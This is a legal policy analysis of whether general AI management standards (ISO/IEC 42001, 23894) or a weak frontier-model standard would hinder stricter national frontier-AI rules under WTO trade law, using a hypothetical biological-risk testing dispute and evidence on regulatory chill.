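ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 probably do little to stop governments from adopting stricter rules on frontier AI, because the two standards are too general to serve as a substitute. A weak standard written specifically for frontier models could be a bigger obstacle.

Critics fear lock-in, in which a weak standard holds back stronger rules. Their legal argument is that once ISO and IEC publish a weak standard, a government that demands more loses the WTO presumption in favour of its rule and may have to defend the rule in a dispute. A government that expects a dispute may delay, weaken or abandon its rule, which researchers call regulatory chill.

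A complainant still has to prove its case at the first step, as it would if no standard existed, so that step is less serious than it sounds. But the standard adds the duty to use it as a basis for the rule and gives opponents an official text to compare the rule with.

Standards can also lock in weaker rules without trade law. A minister who hears that companies already meet an international standard may see no need for legislation, and a certified developer may see no need for further tests.

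### A dispute over biological tests

Suppose a country regulates laboratory computers sold with an advanced AI model installed. It bans the sale of any computer whose model gives people with basic laboratory training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and it requires an evaluator independent of the developer to check this before the sale. An exporting country complains to the WTO, arguing that 42001 and 23894 already deal with AI risk.

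A panel would first ask whether the TBT Agreement applies. The product is a computer, and a limit on what its installed model can do looks like a product characteristic. The panel would probably treat the limit as a technical regulation and the outside test as a conformity assessment procedure, even if the regulating country argued that its law concerns how developers behave.

A WTO panel would then ask whether the standards are relevant. In EC–Sardines, the Appellate Body accepted that a standard is relevant if it bears upon, relates to or is pertinent to the regulation. The exporting country would point out that 42001 makes developers consider foreseeable misuse. The regulating country would reply that both standards are about organisations and neither limits what a product may do. That reply is probably right, but the definition of relevance is loose enough that a careful government would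 prepare to lose this point. For the outside test, the exporting country would do better to cite TS 42119-2, which at least concerns the testing of AI systems.

If the standards are relevant, the next question is whether the regulating country used them as a basis for its law. The exporting country would argue that 42001 lets developers write their own risk criteria, and that the law takes this choice away. The regulating country would answer that 42001 also requires top management to commit to meeting applicable requirements, which implies that laws can add duties. The law therefore doesn't obviously contradict the standard. But the Appellate Body treated the absence of a contradiction as a minimum, so a law that ignored 42001 could still fail. The country could reduce this risk by requiring developers to have a 42001 management system and adding the biological limit to it.

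Even if the regulating country failed on that point, the exporting country would have to prove that the standards were an effective and appropriate way to achieve the law's aim. It would argue that the real aim is public safety, and that the regulating country has defined its aim too narrowly for any general standard to serve. This argument is weak because the Appellate Body recognised each WTO member's right to set its own objectives. The Appellate Body also tied effectiveness to results. A developer can follow 42001 and sell a model without testing its biological capabilities, so the standard cannot reliably keep dangerous models off the market. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, add that a government may not have to use a standard whose level of protection differs from the one it seeks. The exporting country would very likely lose here,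 as Mexico did over the Codex standard in US–COOL.

The remaining question is whether the law restricts trade more than necessary. The regulating country gets no presumption in its favor, but a 42001 certificate would achieve too little to count as an alternative. Letting developers test their own models would be cheaper, but they have a financial interest in passing.

The severity of the risk also helps the regulating country's case. In the food safety case EC–Hormones, the WTO Appellate Body said that responsible governments commonly act with "prudence and precaution" when damage to health could be irreversible. It told panels to bear this in mind when judging whether there is enough scientific evidence. A panel hearing an AI dispute would not have to follow that guidance, but it would probably find it persuasive.

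The exporting country has two better arguments that don't depend on 42001. One is that keeping a model off laboratory computers achieves little if an attacker can use the same model over the internet. To answer this, the regulating country would need a similar rule for online access.

The other concerns who does the testing. Under the WTO agreement, governments must accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that those results give equivalent assurance. A law that accepted only local evaluators would therefore be vulnerable to challenge. A law that demanded a complete new test after every small update would also be vulnerable, because the agreement limits retesting of a modified product to what is needed for adequate confidence that it still meets the requirements.

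If the country exempted its own computer makers, it could lose the case no matter how good its evidence on biological weapons was. It must also normally give exporters reasonable time to adapt.

The law would probably survive a legal challenge if the country applied it equally, accepted competent foreign evaluators and closed the online gap. The country's lawyers would have some extra work because of the existing standards, but the standards would be unlikely to determine the outcome.

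### The same dispute with a weak frontier standard

Now suppose ISO and IEC have adopted a standard on the biological capabilities of frontier models. Under it, developers test their own models by asking beginners to attempt a harmless version of a dangerous laboratory procedure. A model passes if fewer than half of the beginners who use it succeed. The country's law sets the limit at one in ten and still requires an outside evaluator.

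In a hypothetical market of 20 models, an international standard with a test for this danger would keep two off sale, while a country's stricter law would keep six off. The country would then have to justify banning four models that pass the international test. If ISO/IEC 42001 were the only relevant standard, the country could point out that 42001 doesn't require anyone to measure this danger.

| Question | With 42001 and 23894 | With the weak frontier standard |
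|---|---|---|
| Is the standard relevant? | Doubtful | Yes |
| Does the law contradict it? | Probably not | Arguably, since the law bans models that pass |
| Would the standard achieve the law's aim? | No, since developers can skip the test | Partly, since it stops the two most dangerous models |
| Can other governments get the presumption by following it? | Only for rules on management, if at all | Yes, for a rule with the same limit |
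| Is it a plausible alternative to the law? | Hardly | Yes, though it blocks fewer models |

The country could still win, because it can choose a higher level of protection than the standard would achieve. But it could no longer argue that the standard covers a different subject, and it would need evidence that the extra four models were dangerous. The exporting country could reply that experts from dozens of countries had studied the question and settled on a different limit.

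Much would depend on the standard's wording. If it classed models below the threshold as acceptable for sale, a stricter law would resemble the EC's ban on names that the Codex standard allowed. If it only required developers to withhold models above the threshold, governments could still require them to withhold more. SC 42 could remove most of the doubt by stating that the threshold is a minimum and that national authorities may set a stricter one.

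A similar approach worked at the Codex Alimentarius Commission, whose members negotiated guidelines on front-of-package nutrition labels from 2017 to 2021. In the first electronic working group, 14 of the 20 observers represented the food industry and four represented consumers or public health, according to *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025). Health groups feared a text that would allow only weak labels or discourage governments from making labels compulsory, so they pushed for general principles instead of rigid rules.

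The final guidelines allow labels to be voluntary or mandatory "in line with national legislation" and let each government choose a design. Shats and colleagues call this an important victory for public health, but the victory was limited because governments still question other countries' labels in the TBT Committee by asking whether they match international standards.

A frontier standard that copied the Codex guidelines too closely, and so contained only flexible principles, would do little to improve evaluations, although it would not interfere with strict laws. SC 42 could improve evaluations without interfering with those laws by writing specific minimum requirements and explicitly allowing governments to go further.

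### Would an express right to go further help?

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) covers food safety and the spread of pests and diseases. Its Article 3.3 already lets governments aim for more protection than international standards would provide. The TBT Agreement mentions the right to choose a level of protection only in its preamble, subject to conditions such as fair treatment.

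A preamble helps panels interpret a treaty but does not usually create rights by itself. In EC–Sardines, though, the Appellate Body found strong similarities between the two agreements, since both let a government depart from a standard that cannot achieve the government's objective.

| | SPS Agreement | TBT Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| May a government go beyond a standard? | Yes, under Article 3.3 | Yes, if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim |
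| Must it base the rule on a risk assessment? | Yes | No separate duty, but scientific information is relevant |
| What if the evidence is insufficient? | It may act provisionally, then must seek more evidence and review the rule | No equivalent provision |
| What does it gain by following a standard? | The rule counts as necessary, and a panel presumes it consistent with the agreement and the GATT | A panel presumes only that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade |

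Governments' express right to be more cautious than international standards is harder to use than it looks. In EC–Hormones, the European Communities banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Appellate Body confirmed the right but still ruled against the ban. Lam (2026), in *Backtracking Under Scrutiny*, explains that the evidence showed a general cancer risk from the hormones but did not address the specific risk from residues in meat. The ban therefore lacked an adequate risk assessment.

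A frontier AI regulator would find that kind of evidence even harder to produce. It might show that a model helps beginners in a laboratory, yet have no record of real attacks to estimate the public risk from. Adding the SPS rule to the TBT Agreement could therefore make strict AI laws harder to defend. Downes (2015), in *Worth Shopping Around*, notes that the SPS Agreement is commonly considered the greater constraint on governments because it demands scientific evidence.

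The SPS rule on provisional measures would be more useful. A government could require biological tests now, collect the results and review the requirement after a few years. The TBT Agreement does not prohibit such a law, and a scheduled review would help the government comply with Article 2.3, which forbids keeping a regulation once the reasons for it have disappeared.

### Do standards deter governments in practice?

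There is decent evidence that trade rules deter some governments from adopting stricter rules, but much less evidence that international standards are the cause. Most of this evidence comes from food, alcohol and tobacco regulation.

Milsom, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health*, interviewed 36 people involved in South African policy on food, alcohol or trade. Health officials said they designed rules from the start to avoid trade complaints, which limited their options and slowed them down. They could depart from an international standard if they had good local evidence, but their department had little money for research, so they often relied on what Codex or the World Health Organization had already recommended.

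This is the clearest example of a standard limiting what governments do, and it happened without a formal dispute. But the same interviews contain evidence against lock-in. Codex had no guidance on front-of-package labels at the time, which helped delay South Africa's own labels. Officials may find it harder to act with no standard to cite than with a mediocre one.

South Africa also went beyond international recommendations in at least one case. The food industry complained that proposed limits on marketing baby formula covered items, such as pacifiers, that the Codex and WHO texts did not. The government adopted some of the most comprehensive rules in the world anyway. But it withdrew its plan for larger health warnings on alcohol after companies and trading partners objected. Milsom and colleagues attribute the withdrawal mainly to practical problems, such as how to calculate one-eighth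 of a bottle's surface, and say trade concerns may also have contributed.

The study covers one country and depends on what people remembered and were willing to say. The researchers struggled to recruit officials in more political roles, who may have known about pressure that the participants never saw.

Chile introduced mandatory warning labels even though food companies told it that WTO law did not allow them, Dorlach and Mertenskötter (2020) report. Indonesia's health ministry began work on a similar label in 2010, but Dorlach and Mertenskötter present this as a case where companies overpowered the regulator with a self-interested reading of trade law. Both countries faced the same WTO rules, so the rules alone can't explain the difference.

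A dispute over one country's rules can delay similar rules in others, as happened with tobacco. South Africa delayed its plan for plain cigarette packs by about two years while it waited for the outcome of the cases against Australia, according to trade officials whom Milsom and colleagues interviewed. *Protecting noncommunicable disease prevention policy in trade and investment agreements* reports that New Zealand also waited. In the 1990s, Canada abandoned plain packaging largely because companies threatened to seek compensation under an investment agreement, according to *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*.

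These cases are weak evidence about standards, because Canada's main worry was a claim for damages and the WHO guidelines on tobacco supported plain packaging. They do suggest that the first country to pass a strict frontier AI law could help others by successfully defending it against a legal challenge, and that others may do nothing until the challenge is over.

Lam's study covers 50,599 draft regulations that governments notified to the WTO under the TBT and SPS agreements from 2010 to 2024. Governments later modified 3,434 of them, or nearly 7%. Using the European Union's public records of comments to and from other governments, Lam estimated that, for a country like Canada, a comment raised the probability of a change from 6.1% to 10.8%.

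This suggests that informal pressure can change rules. It doesn't prove that comments caused all the extra changes, since governments probably comment most on badly designed rules that would have changed anyway. Lam's data also don't show whether a change weakened a rule or just clarified it, or whether the draft was stricter than an international standard.

International standards often come up in governments' trade complaints. Wijkström and McDaniels found that 129 of the 364 concerns raised in the TBT Committee up to November 2012 involved them, and that members mentioned ISO more than any other standards body. For example, the EU objected when Mexico proposed lower limits on lead and cadmium in pottery than ISO's. Mexico replied that it wanted more health protection.

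Poorer countries are more exposed to this pressure. *WHO response to WTO member state challenges on tobacco, food and beverage* counts 82 challenges to food and drink regulations in the committee from 1995 to 2016. High-income countries raised most of the challenges to health measures in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The pressure could be similarly uneven for AI, since a small country that required outside tests of frontier models would usually be regulating imports from the United States or China.

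### A floor or a ceiling?

Defenders of international standards can point out that the EU and several American states have adopted stricter duties for frontier developers than anything in 42001 or 23894. California enacted SB 53 almost two years after ISO and IEC published 42001, so the standard did not prevent it.

This is good evidence that the current standards do not stop a determined government with a large market, but weaker evidence about other governments. The EU and California can afford lawyers and technical staff, and companies are reluctant to leave their markets. Many of the new duties also apply to developers as organisations, and the TBT Agreement may not cover such duties. Nobody can count the rules that smaller governments considered and dropped without announcing them.

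The American laws are also vulnerable because they depend on the federal government to defend them in a trade dispute. The TBT Agreement makes the federal government responsible for state rules, so another country would bring its complaint against the United States, not California. A federal government that disliked a state's AI law might defend it weakly, or might cite the complaint as a reason to override it.

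The other reply to the lock-in argument is that a modest standard improves practice in places with no rules. This is persuasive for most uses of AI. If a country without an AI law asked its hospitals and banks to follow 42001, they would have to assign responsibilities, consider harm to the public and record who accepted the remaining risk. The South African interviews suggest that some governments act sooner when they have an international text to rely on. That California might have preferred something stronger is a poor reason to deny them one.

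The argument is less convincing for frontier AI, because a few developers supply the same models to much of the world. If one large market requires an outside test for biological risks, users elsewhere may benefit from any safeguards the developer adds as a result. The harm from losing that requirement could therefore outweigh the benefit of several smaller countries adopting ISO/IEC 42001. This depends on the developer using the same safeguards everywhere, which it might not do if they were expensive or unpopular with customers.

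Governments can use a general standard as a minimum and add their own frontier rules. They could accept a 42001 certificate as evidence of good management but state in law that it does not replace a capability test. They should also specify exactly what harm the law is meant to prevent, because a vague aim such as "trustworthy AI" would make it easier for a complainant to argue that 42001 is enough.

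Governments have even more freedom when they are the customer. Article 1.4 of the TBT Agreement excludes specifications that government bodies set for their own purchases, although separate procurement rules may apply. A health ministry could require an outside test of an advanced model's biological risks before buying it. The supplier's government could not object under the TBT Agreement that ISO/IEC 42001 does not require such a test.
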